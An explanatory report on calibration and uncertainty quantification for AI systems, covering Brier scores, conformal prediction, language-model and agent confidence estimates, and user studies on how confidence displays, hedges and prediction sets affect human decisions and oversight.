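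The measured calibration error depends on how analysts group answers by stated confidence, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. If answers given with 72% confidence are right 62% of the time, and an equal number given with 78% confidence are right 88% of the time, a single group covering 70% to 80% would show no error because the differences cancel out. Separating the answers into two narrower groups would show an error of 0.10.

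Calibration on its own is also easy to achieve. If 10% of patients have a disease, a forecaster who says 10% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. To catch this, analysts also report the AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank sick patients above healthy ones, or the Brier score. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster who knows the true chance does best by stating it. The table compares three forecasters on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

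| Forecast | ECE | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 40% for 200 patients, of whom 80 are ill, and 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 |
| 80% for the same 200 patients and 5% for the rest | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.83 |

The last forecaster has a worse Brier score than the one who says 10% for everyone, but would be far more help to a doctor choosing whom to examine first.

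In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it try. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10% every time would have scored 0.093. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle. The test probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence somewhat, because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated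 at 50% or more, which tends to select problems whose chances it overestimated.

### Rescaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The main methods differ in what they need and what they cost.

| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A network's raw scores, and labelled cases held back from training | Corrected probabilities | Almost none |
| Ensemble | Several networks trained for the same task | Average probabilities and a measure of disagreement | With five networks, about five times the training and running |
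| Bayesian approximation | A network with many plausible settings of its weights | Average probabilities and their spread | From repeated runs for each case to much longer training |
| Conformal prediction | Any model's scores, and labelled cases held back from training | A prediction set | Almost none |

A neural network that classifies images produces a raw score *z* for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. Nothing in the formula makes those numbers agree with real frequencies, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Temperature scaling corrects them by dividing every raw score by the same number *T*:

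*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Developers choose the *T* that makes the true labels of the held-back cases most probable. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the ordinary formula with *T* = 1 gives 84%, 11% and 4%. With *T* = 2 it gives 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the labels never changes, so the method can reduce overconfidence but doesn't make the system more accurate. Because the same *T* applies to every case, it can't correct a network that is overconfident about dark skin and underconfident about light skin. Other methods calibrate many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues consider the amount of data they need impractical when there are many labels.

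An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Its answer is the average of their probabilities, and their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance splits exactly:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + variance of *p*ₘ,

where *p*ₘ is the probability from network *m* and *p̄* is the average. If every network gives 50%, the total is 0.25, and all of it is in the part that represents aleatory uncertainty. If half of them give 90% and half give 10%, the total is still 0.25, but now 0.16 of it comes from disagreement. A doctor who saw only the average would read 50% both times. The split is still only as good as the networks, which may all have learned the same mistake.

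Bayesian methods treat the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as unknown. They start from a range of plausible weights, give more influence to those that fit the training data *D* well, and average the predictions:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

The calculation is easy when there is only one unknown. If a machine has passed 8 of 10 tests, and every pass rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, its estimated pass rate is 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After 800 passes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The epistemic uncertainty about the rate has nearly gone, but the aleatory uncertainty about whether the machine will pass its next test remains.

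Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with relatively little computation. It runs the same photograph through the network perhaps 50 times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty. The spread depends partly on how many units the developer chooses to switch off, so it means little until somebody has compared it with actual errors. More accurate approximations need more computation, which Hullman and colleagues say limits their use for images and text.

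### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers designed to contain the true one a chosen percentage of the time. Suppose the skin software assigns each photograph one of four labels, and its developers want sets that contain the true label for 90% of photographs.

1. They hold back 99 photographs with known diagnoses from training.
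2. They give each photograph a score of one minus the probability that the software gave to the true label. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. (If the result isn't a whole number, they round it up.) Say this score is 0.82.
4. For each new photograph, they keep every label whose score would be at most 0.82, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.18.

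For a new photograph, the software gives 0.55 to a harmless mole, 0.25 to an age spot, 0.12 to melanoma and 0.08 to a wart. The prediction set contains mole and age spot.

The guarantee is that

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 90%.

The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new photograph's score is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 positions, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores, so the set contains the true label. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets are then longer.

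With 99 calibration cases, the highest rate the developers can promise without listing every label is 99%. Promising 99.5% would take at least 199 cases. The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples they might have drawn. For the one they did draw, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which would fall to 0.3 points with 10,000 cases.

The 95% guarantee for a prediction set describes how often the procedure succeeds over many patients. For a particular patient, the chance that the set contains the disease could be much higher or lower. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose 95% prediction set contains diseases B and D, and say this means that the disease is one of those two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues rightly call that kind of reading a mistake.

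Suppose the sets contain the truth for 95% of easy photographs, which make up four fifths of the total, and for 70% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%,

and the guarantee holds. But a doctor who asks for help mainly with the difficult photographs will find the true diagnosis missing from almost a third of the sets.

In the example above, the set left out melanoma even though the software had given it a 12% chance. No sensible doctor would rule out melanoma at that probability. The method treats every missing label as equally bad, and it can meet its target while regularly leaving out a rare disease, because rare diseases contribute little to the average.

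Developers can set a separate threshold for each label, using only cases where that label was true. This guarantees 90% coverage for melanoma patients as a group, but with fewer than nine melanoma cases, the procedure has to put melanoma in every set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) covers identifying plants and animals from photographs, with up to 8,142 species in a collection and very few pictures of some. Separate thresholds make the sets far too long for anyone to check. One compromise it proposes is a weighted average of the common threshold and the separate ones. At a 90% target, this guarantees only 80% coverage overall, although coverage stayed close to 90% in the paper's experiments.

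The developers could also set thresholds for groups they can recognise in advance, such as photographs from one type of camera. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

### Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

All of these estimates come from past cases, so distribution shift can make them inaccurate. Suppose a specialist clinic adopts the skin software, and half of its photographs are difficult. Even if the rates for easy and difficult photographs stay at 95% and 70%, the overall rate falls to 82.5%, while the software still displays 90%.

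If developers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give the difficult calibration cases more weight. If they don't, they can adjust the threshold as results come in. For a 90% target, a simple rule raises the threshold by 0.009 after every miss and lowers it by 0.001 after every success. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses, however the data have changed. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two thresholds for a system that revises a list proposed by a human expert. Experts may change what they propose as they learn how the system behaves, so using the system can itself shift the data. Such rules need the true answer soon after each case. They also control only the long-run average, so a series of misses among one group of patients can go unnoticed.

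An input unlike anything in the training data causes a worse problem. If someone photographs a carpet, the skin software still has to divide 100% probability among mole, age spot, melanoma and wart. No prediction set can contain the right answer, because "carpet" isn't one of the labels.

Classifiers often don't spread their probabilities evenly across the classes when an input is unlike their training data. Suppose a simple classifier computes the probability of melanoma as 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)), where *x* is a measured feature that ranged from −1 to 1 in training. The probability is 88% at *x* = 1 and over 99.999% at *x* = 10, far outside the training data. An ensemble doesn't necessarily help. Two more classifiers with 1.8 and 2.2 in place of the 2 would give 86% and 90% at *x* = 1, but all three would be practically certain at *x* = 10, so they would agree more closely outside the training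 range than within it.

A separate detector can instead measure how far a new input lies from the training examples, usually using the network's own features, and raise an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. It will miss unfamiliar inputs whose differences the features don't capture, and it will also raise false alarms. If the developers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar photographs exceed it, a clinic that takes 1,000 familiar photographs and 2 unfamiliar ones a day will get about ten false alarms daily and at most two correct ones.

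### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and people commonly use three methods to get a confidence figure from it.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. Alternatively, developers with access to the model's internal probabilities can multiply together the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a product of 0.36. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers use the geometric mean instead, here 0.71. Neither figure is directly the chance that the answer is true, because the probability of one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The third method, which avoids this problem, is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness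 in the model's choice of words, group the replies by meaning and take the share in the largest group.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers from five fairly small open models on four sets of questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. But the token probabilities depended heavily on the text placed before the answer. When the answer followed only the bare question, they averaged 0.15 and ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. When it followed the prompt that had produced it, they averaged 0.73 and had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The average ECE was almost identical in both settings, even though the probabilities were far too low in the first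 and too high in the second. A supplier that reports token probabilities as "better calibrated" should therefore also report what text preceded the answer when it measured them.

Agreement between samples works well for some models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations with 50 samples per question. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even when they were small. They argue that if a base model gave 70% probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

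Most people use models that have been trained further to please users or earn rewards, and these models were often overconfident. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, causing overconfidence in some cases and underconfidence in others. On school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

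*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models that takes the majority answer, usually among four samples, and averages the confidence stated in the samples that agree with it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on questions like those used in training and 0.31 on different ones. Retraining the model for calibration reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, but the estimates were still worse on unfamiliar questions.

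Stated confidence matters most in practice because anyone can ask a model for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. These scores partly reflect how many questions each model got right, so they don't measure calibration alone.

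An overseer may also learn very little from good calibration on an easy test. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% when reading simple charts and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right 84% of the time. A model that nearly always states confidence in the high nineties will look well calibrated if the questions are easy enough. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy dropped to 79% when it had to find its evidence in a folder full of irrelevant documents.

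### Agents on long tasks

Agents' confidence figures for work that may take dozens of steps are usually much too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each piece of code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
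|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the code was correct, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so it was no better at telling them apart. Simply rescaling the original estimates reduced the ECE further, to 0.01. But with an AUC of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates must lie close to the 35% average, so they do little to distinguish good code from bad.

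How well a confidence estimate predicts success also depends on when it is taken. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed five open models as they searched the web for answers to hard questions, and recorded their stated confidence at every step. Halfway through, stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. No signal tested at that point, including token probabilities, had an average AUC above 0.60. At the end, the AUC of stated confidence jumped to 0.85, although the models were still overconfident.

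The likely reason is that the agents kept changing approach. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5. Low confidence in a search the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about the final answer, so an overseer should probably ignore the agent's confidence until it finishes. At that point, flagging every answer with confidence below 80% would catch 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged answers would be wrong. On command-line tasks, where early actions constrain later ones, confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

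Li and colleagues also got AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of the command-line tasks, much higher than Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. A company can't assume either result applies to its own agent.

Developers can train an agent to estimate its chances of success more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model at every step according to the Brier score of its stated confidence against the final outcome. On simulated household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without loss of performance. The agent mostly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more difficulty distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, the distinction an overseer would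 want when watching a live attempt.

### Why repeated samples can agree on the same error

If a model gives the same answer 15 times, the agreement shows only how likely the model is to give that answer. The samples aren't independent evidence that the answer is correct, because they all come from the same learned probabilities. Repeated runs of the hospital simulation likewise couldn't reveal an error that every run shared.

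The sampling method can make the agreement look even stronger. Suppose a model gives 80% to a wrong one-word answer and 20% to the right one. With ordinary sampling, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.5. This is the same *T* as in temperature scaling, but here it makes the probabilities more extreme. The wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance of 15 identical wrong answers rises to 40%.

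In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these settings, 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, to find consistent errors, which models repeat every time. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. A standard measure of how much the samples differ in meaning separated inconsistent errors from right answers with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. For consistent errors, the AUCs were between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. The causes are still unclear, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may pick up common misconceptions from their training text or biases from later training.

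A different model can help catch consistent errors, because it may not have learned the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. But models from different companies can still share a bias. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any code existed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A second model is therefore a better check on facts than on predictions of whether an agent will succeed.

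## Presenting uncertainty to the person who decides

A well-calibrated estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the display leaves out the part the decision depends on. That part varies with how harmful each possible error would be.

### The probability at which to act

A doctor looking at a mark on a patient's skin has to decide whether to take a tissue sample. Let a missed melanoma cost *M* and an unnecessary sample cost *F*. If the probability of melanoma is *p*, leaving the mark alone has an expected cost of *pM*, and taking a sample has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The sample is the cheaper choice when

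*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed melanoma does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the doctor should take a sample when the probability of melanoma is above 1/10. At a probability of 15%, the expected harm is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for leaving the mark alone and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for taking a sample. The doctor should therefore take the sample, even though the mark is probably not melanoma.

Suppose calibrated software divides 1,000 photographs into 100 with a 60% chance of melanoma, 200 with a 15% chance and 700 with a 2% chance. These groups contain 60, 30 and 14 melanomas. The table shows what happens if the doctor makes the best possible use of each display.

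| Display | Who gets a sample | Melanomas missed | Unnecessary samples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | 0 | 896 | 896 |
| Likeliest label | The 60% group | 44 | 40 | 436 |
| "Likely" above 50%, "unlikely" below | The 60% group | 44 | 40 | 436 |
| 90% prediction set | The 60% group | 44 | 40 | 436 |
| 98% prediction set | The 60% and 15% groups | 14 | 210 | 336 |
| Probability | The 60% and 15% groups | 14 | 210 | 336 |

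The label "no melanoma" covers both the 15% group and the 2% group. The average chance of melanoma across those 900 patients is 4.9%, so a doctor who sees only the label has good reason to leave them all alone. The word "unlikely" also covers both groups, and one doctor may take it to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 30%.

The 90% prediction set is no better, because here it contains a single label for every patient. The 98% set also includes melanoma for the first two groups, so the doctor can act on both. A set is therefore useful here only if its coverage rate suits the harm each kind of error would cause, and a developer who picks 90% out of habit won't have checked that.

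An interval around the probability, such as "5% to 30%", includes values on both sides of the threshold. If the doctor has to decide now, they need the average of 15%, which can't be worked out from the interval alone. The interval's width helps them decide whether to look for more information first.

Hullman and colleagues define the value of a display as how much it reduces an ideal user's expected loss, compared with taking the best single action for everyone. By that measure, the probability is worth 896 − 336 = 560 and the label is worth 460. They also object to judging decisions by accuracy. In the same example, the doctor who sees probabilities makes 224 errors and the doctor who sees labels makes only 84, but the 224 errors result in a smaller total loss. Yet most experiments on uncertainty displays measure accuracy or acceptance, which give equal weight to a missed melanoma and an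 unnecessary sample.

A doctor needs to see a probability, not just "take a sample", because the harms of a wrong decision vary between patients. For a frail patient, missing a melanoma might be only four times as harmful as taking an unnecessary sample, which raises the threshold for sampling to 20%. A probability also lets the doctor use information the software doesn't have. Suppose the software gives 15%, and the patient mentions a change that is four times as common with melanoma as without it. If that change is unrelated to anything visible in the photograph, the odds rise fourfold from 0.15/0.85, and the probability becomes 41%.

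The 15% is calibrated only to the data the software had, so a doctor who relies on it despite having better information can make a worse decision. When the person has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions, though an organisation may still want a human involved for liability reasons.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

The clear rule for using a calibrated probability is to compare it with the threshold. Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set has no such rule for someone who wants to minimize average loss, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more probable. Suppose a 90% set contains age spot and melanoma, and age spots are 20 times as common among the clinic's patients. A doctor who treats the two as equally likely puts melanoma at 50% and takes a sample. A doctor who divides the 90% according to how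 common the two conditions are puts melanoma at about 4% and doesn't take one. Either figure may differ from the actual rate of melanoma among patients with that set.

People use prediction sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants labelled images, choosing from about 1,000 possible labels. Some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set first and looked at the image with those labels in mind.

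Whether a prediction set helps also depends on the doctor's expertise. A doctor who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from the set, because the software computes it from the photograph. If the doctor knew nothing about that relation, they could rely only on past records of which sets went with which diseases, and would be an odd choice to make the decision. Sets can help doctors between these extremes, for instance by reducing the number of labels they consider when there isn't time to consider 1,000.

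Hullman and colleagues accept that prediction sets suit one kind of decision maker, someone who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst loss they are likely to face. They cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the best strategy for this person is to pick the action whose worst outcome, across the possibilities in the set, is least bad.

Even this rule can lead to a worse decision for the patient. The skin software's earlier set of mole and age spot left out melanoma, which had a 12% probability. A doctor following the rule would take no sample, with an expected loss of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, compared with 0.88 for taking one. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses this problem in theory by designing the sets and the decision rule together to keep the expected loss low under the least favourable conditions that the coverage rate permits.

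The main experimental evidence for prediction sets comes from Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set. The three-item lists and the sets contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets were shorter when the model was more certain. Effect sizes are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between people.

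| Task | Sets containing the right answer | Average set size | Effect against three-item lists | Effect against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Naming the emotion in an online comment | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Classifying a name in a sentence | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All these gains were statistically significant and were largest when the set contained only one answer. People also relied on the sets to about the right degree. For the emotions, they chose an answer from the set 92% of the time, which matched the stated coverage. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

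This result doesn't refute Hullman and colleagues, because the experiment compared one kind of list with another and didn't show anyone a probability. The emotion task suggests that leaving out probabilities may have made people less accurate. The right answer was in the set 92% of the time, but people with sets chose it only 59% of the time. The model's first choice, which the display didn't identify, was right 67% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names, though not at naming objects.

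Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust sets of different sizes. A doctor who finds out the correct diagnosis weeks later, or never, can't learn this so easily. On the evidence so far, a list whose length varies with the model's certainty is better than one of fixed length, but this isn't evidence that it beats a ranked list with probabilities.

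Designers can also force people to choose from the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) calls this a strict design and free choice a lenient one, and reports that strict designs give higher accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues note that the first study, by Straitouri and colleagues, used simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later ran a study with people, and Hullman and colleagues report that the participants were also more accurate when restricted to the set.

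Users who must choose from the set cannot correct it. With 90% coverage, the set omits the right answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, so they are certain to get those wrong. If they would have got 30 of those right on their own, the restriction has to prevent more than 30 errors in the other 900 cases to be worthwhile. This may work well for sorting photographs, but it suits oversight poorly because the overseer cannot override the system in exactly those cases where it has excluded the right answer.

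### What confidence scores do to reliance

The simplest display puts a percentage next to the system's answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in an influential early experiment in 2020. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases where the system had low confidence.

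Even if a confidence score correctly identifies the cases where the system is weakest, handing them to the overseer won't improve accuracy if the overseer finds them just as hard. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 800 high-confidence cases and 60% of 200 low-confidence cases, which makes 880 right answers. If the overseer takes over the 200 and is also right on 60% of them, the total is still 880. If the overseer is right on 85% of them, it rises to 930. Cresswell and colleagues saw signs that people and models find the same cases hard, since people without any help did worse on the examples for which the model produced larger prediction sets.

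*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of added support. Before seeing any added support, participants who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases when the AI suggestion was wrong. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (*p* = 0.004), but that group had only 18 people, and a third look at the same question may account for part of the gain.

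Confidence scores can also be wrong, and the harm depends on where the threshold lies. In the melanoma example, suppose the software shows 90% for the patients whose true chance is 60%. The doctor would take samples from them either way, so the total loss doesn't change. If the software instead shows 5% for the 200 patients whose true chance is 15%, the doctor leaves them alone and the total loss rises from 336 to 436. Yet this second error adds less to the expected calibration error (ECE) than the first, 0.02 compared with 0.03. Hullman and colleagues note that the ECE gives only a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting miscalibrated scores. An overseer should therefore ask how well calibrated the system is near the probability at which they would change their decision.

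A miscalibrated confidence score may still contain a lot of information. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of an AI system reported low confidence when it was likely to be right and high confidence when it was likely to be wrong. An ideal observer could have read the scale backwards and judged with 97% accuracy whether the system was right. People need to see whether the answers turn out to be right before they can discover that the scale is reversed.

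### How the system's confidence affects people's own

An overseer who disagrees with a system has to weigh its confidence against their own. This works only if the two are reasonably independent, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that they aren't. Their 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. Without its help, the participants were right only 64% of the time.

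While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved towards the AI's average. In the final stage, when they worked without the AI, their confidence was still closer to that average than it had been at the start. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised them, competed with them (the more confident answer won) or made the decisions while they watched. Immediate feedback on each answer weakened the effect, and with feedback the change was not statistically significant in the final stage.

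In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any movement towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage, but not in the later stages. Among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration also rejected more of its correct predictions and made less accurate final decisions, though these correlations don't establish the cause.

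Li and colleagues had no comparison group that went through all three stages without the AI, so some of the rise in confidence may come from practice, even though accuracy didn't improve. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in confidence left after other factors, while the correctness of its advice accounted for 3%. The difference in confidence was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

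A hospital might plan to accept either the radiologist's answer or the software's, whichever comes with more confidence. If the radiologist's confidence has moved towards the software's average, the comparison no longer identifies the cases where the radiologist knows better. Displaying the software's confidence can weaken the independent judgement the overseer was there to provide.

### Does hedged language help people spot errors?

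Language model answers usually convey uncertainty in words, if at all. In September 2026, Poelitz and colleagues reported an experiment that distinguishes whether such hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

In the puzzle task, a human helper sees the target pattern and describes each piece to an AI worker, which picks from 24 similar-looking pieces. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who took the helper's point of view and decided whether to accept the AI's choice, change it or ask for more information. Only about 36% of the AI's choices were right. Each participant saw one of five versions, and 41 to 43 people saw each version.

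| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| The message plus an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| The description, plus hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| The description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
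| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right from wrong at all. Simply describing the piece helped a great deal, because they could compare the description with the one they had in mind. When the researchers, who knew the answers, added hedges to about half of the errors, people did about as well as those who could see the board. (The further drop in accepted errors was only just statistically significant.)

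No real system can hedge this way, since that would require identifying which answers were wrong. The realistic version added the same wording whenever the AI's stated uncertainty passed a threshold. People noticed these hedges and judged the AI less confident, but they became no better at spotting errors. When the AI hedged a correct choice, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. When it made an error without hedging, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

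The hedges failed because the uncertainty behind them barely helped identify wrong choices. Of the hedged choices, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all choices. Other tests partly explain why. When the researchers added look-alike pieces to the board, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely increased. The models often put most of their probability on one look-alike instead of spreading it over several.

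Per 100 choices, people given the realistic hedges accepted about 4 fewer wrong ones and questioned about 7 more right ones than people given the description alone. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if both are real, the hedges would do more good than harm when a wrong piece is more than about one and a half times as bad as a needless question. But if errors were that bad and nearly two thirds of the choices were wrong, the helper should question every choice anyway.

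### Forecast bands in nurse scheduling

All these experiments used volunteers on tasks with no consequences. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) worked instead with staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four of them nurses. Participants used a prototype that forecast the demand for care and staff absences over the next 30 days.

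Each participant tried three versions. One had only a forecast line. Another added a shaded band showing a 95% interval, with a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The last also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with what happened. After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7.

| Version | Average confidence | Finding days that need action | Finding the day with the most certain demand forecast |
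|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.96 | – |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

(The last two columns use the F1 score, which is 1 when a person names all the right days and no wrong ones.)

Planners' confidence fell significantly when the band appeared. Most hadn't understood the band, so the drop wasn't clearly an improvement, even if they had been too sure of an uncertain forecast before. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest. Some confused the band with the forecast itself, and the explanatory note didn't solve the problem. Planners' confidence also wasn't clearly related to how well they did.

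Even those who understood the band didn't always know how to use it. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning spare staff for days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain.

A sample of 16 from one hospital can't show how planners in general would respond. Participants always saw the version with past forecasts last, so practice may explain why their confidence partly recovered. The prototype highlighted the days that needed action, which partly explains the high scores for finding them. Rollwagen and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies people understood prediction intervals without explanation and became more confident with them. They suggest that the users and the setting may explain the difference.

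### One forecast in four formats

The same cost-based threshold can turn a forecast interval into a staffing plan. Suppose the forecast for a late shift is 12 nurses, with a 95% interval of 8 to 16, and being one nurse short costs nine times as much as having one too many. The planner should keep adding nurses as long as the chance of needing another is above 10%. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that 14 nurses will be too few and a 7% chance that 15 will be, so the planner should schedule 15.

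| Format | What the planner sees | How to get to 15 nurses |
|---|---|---|
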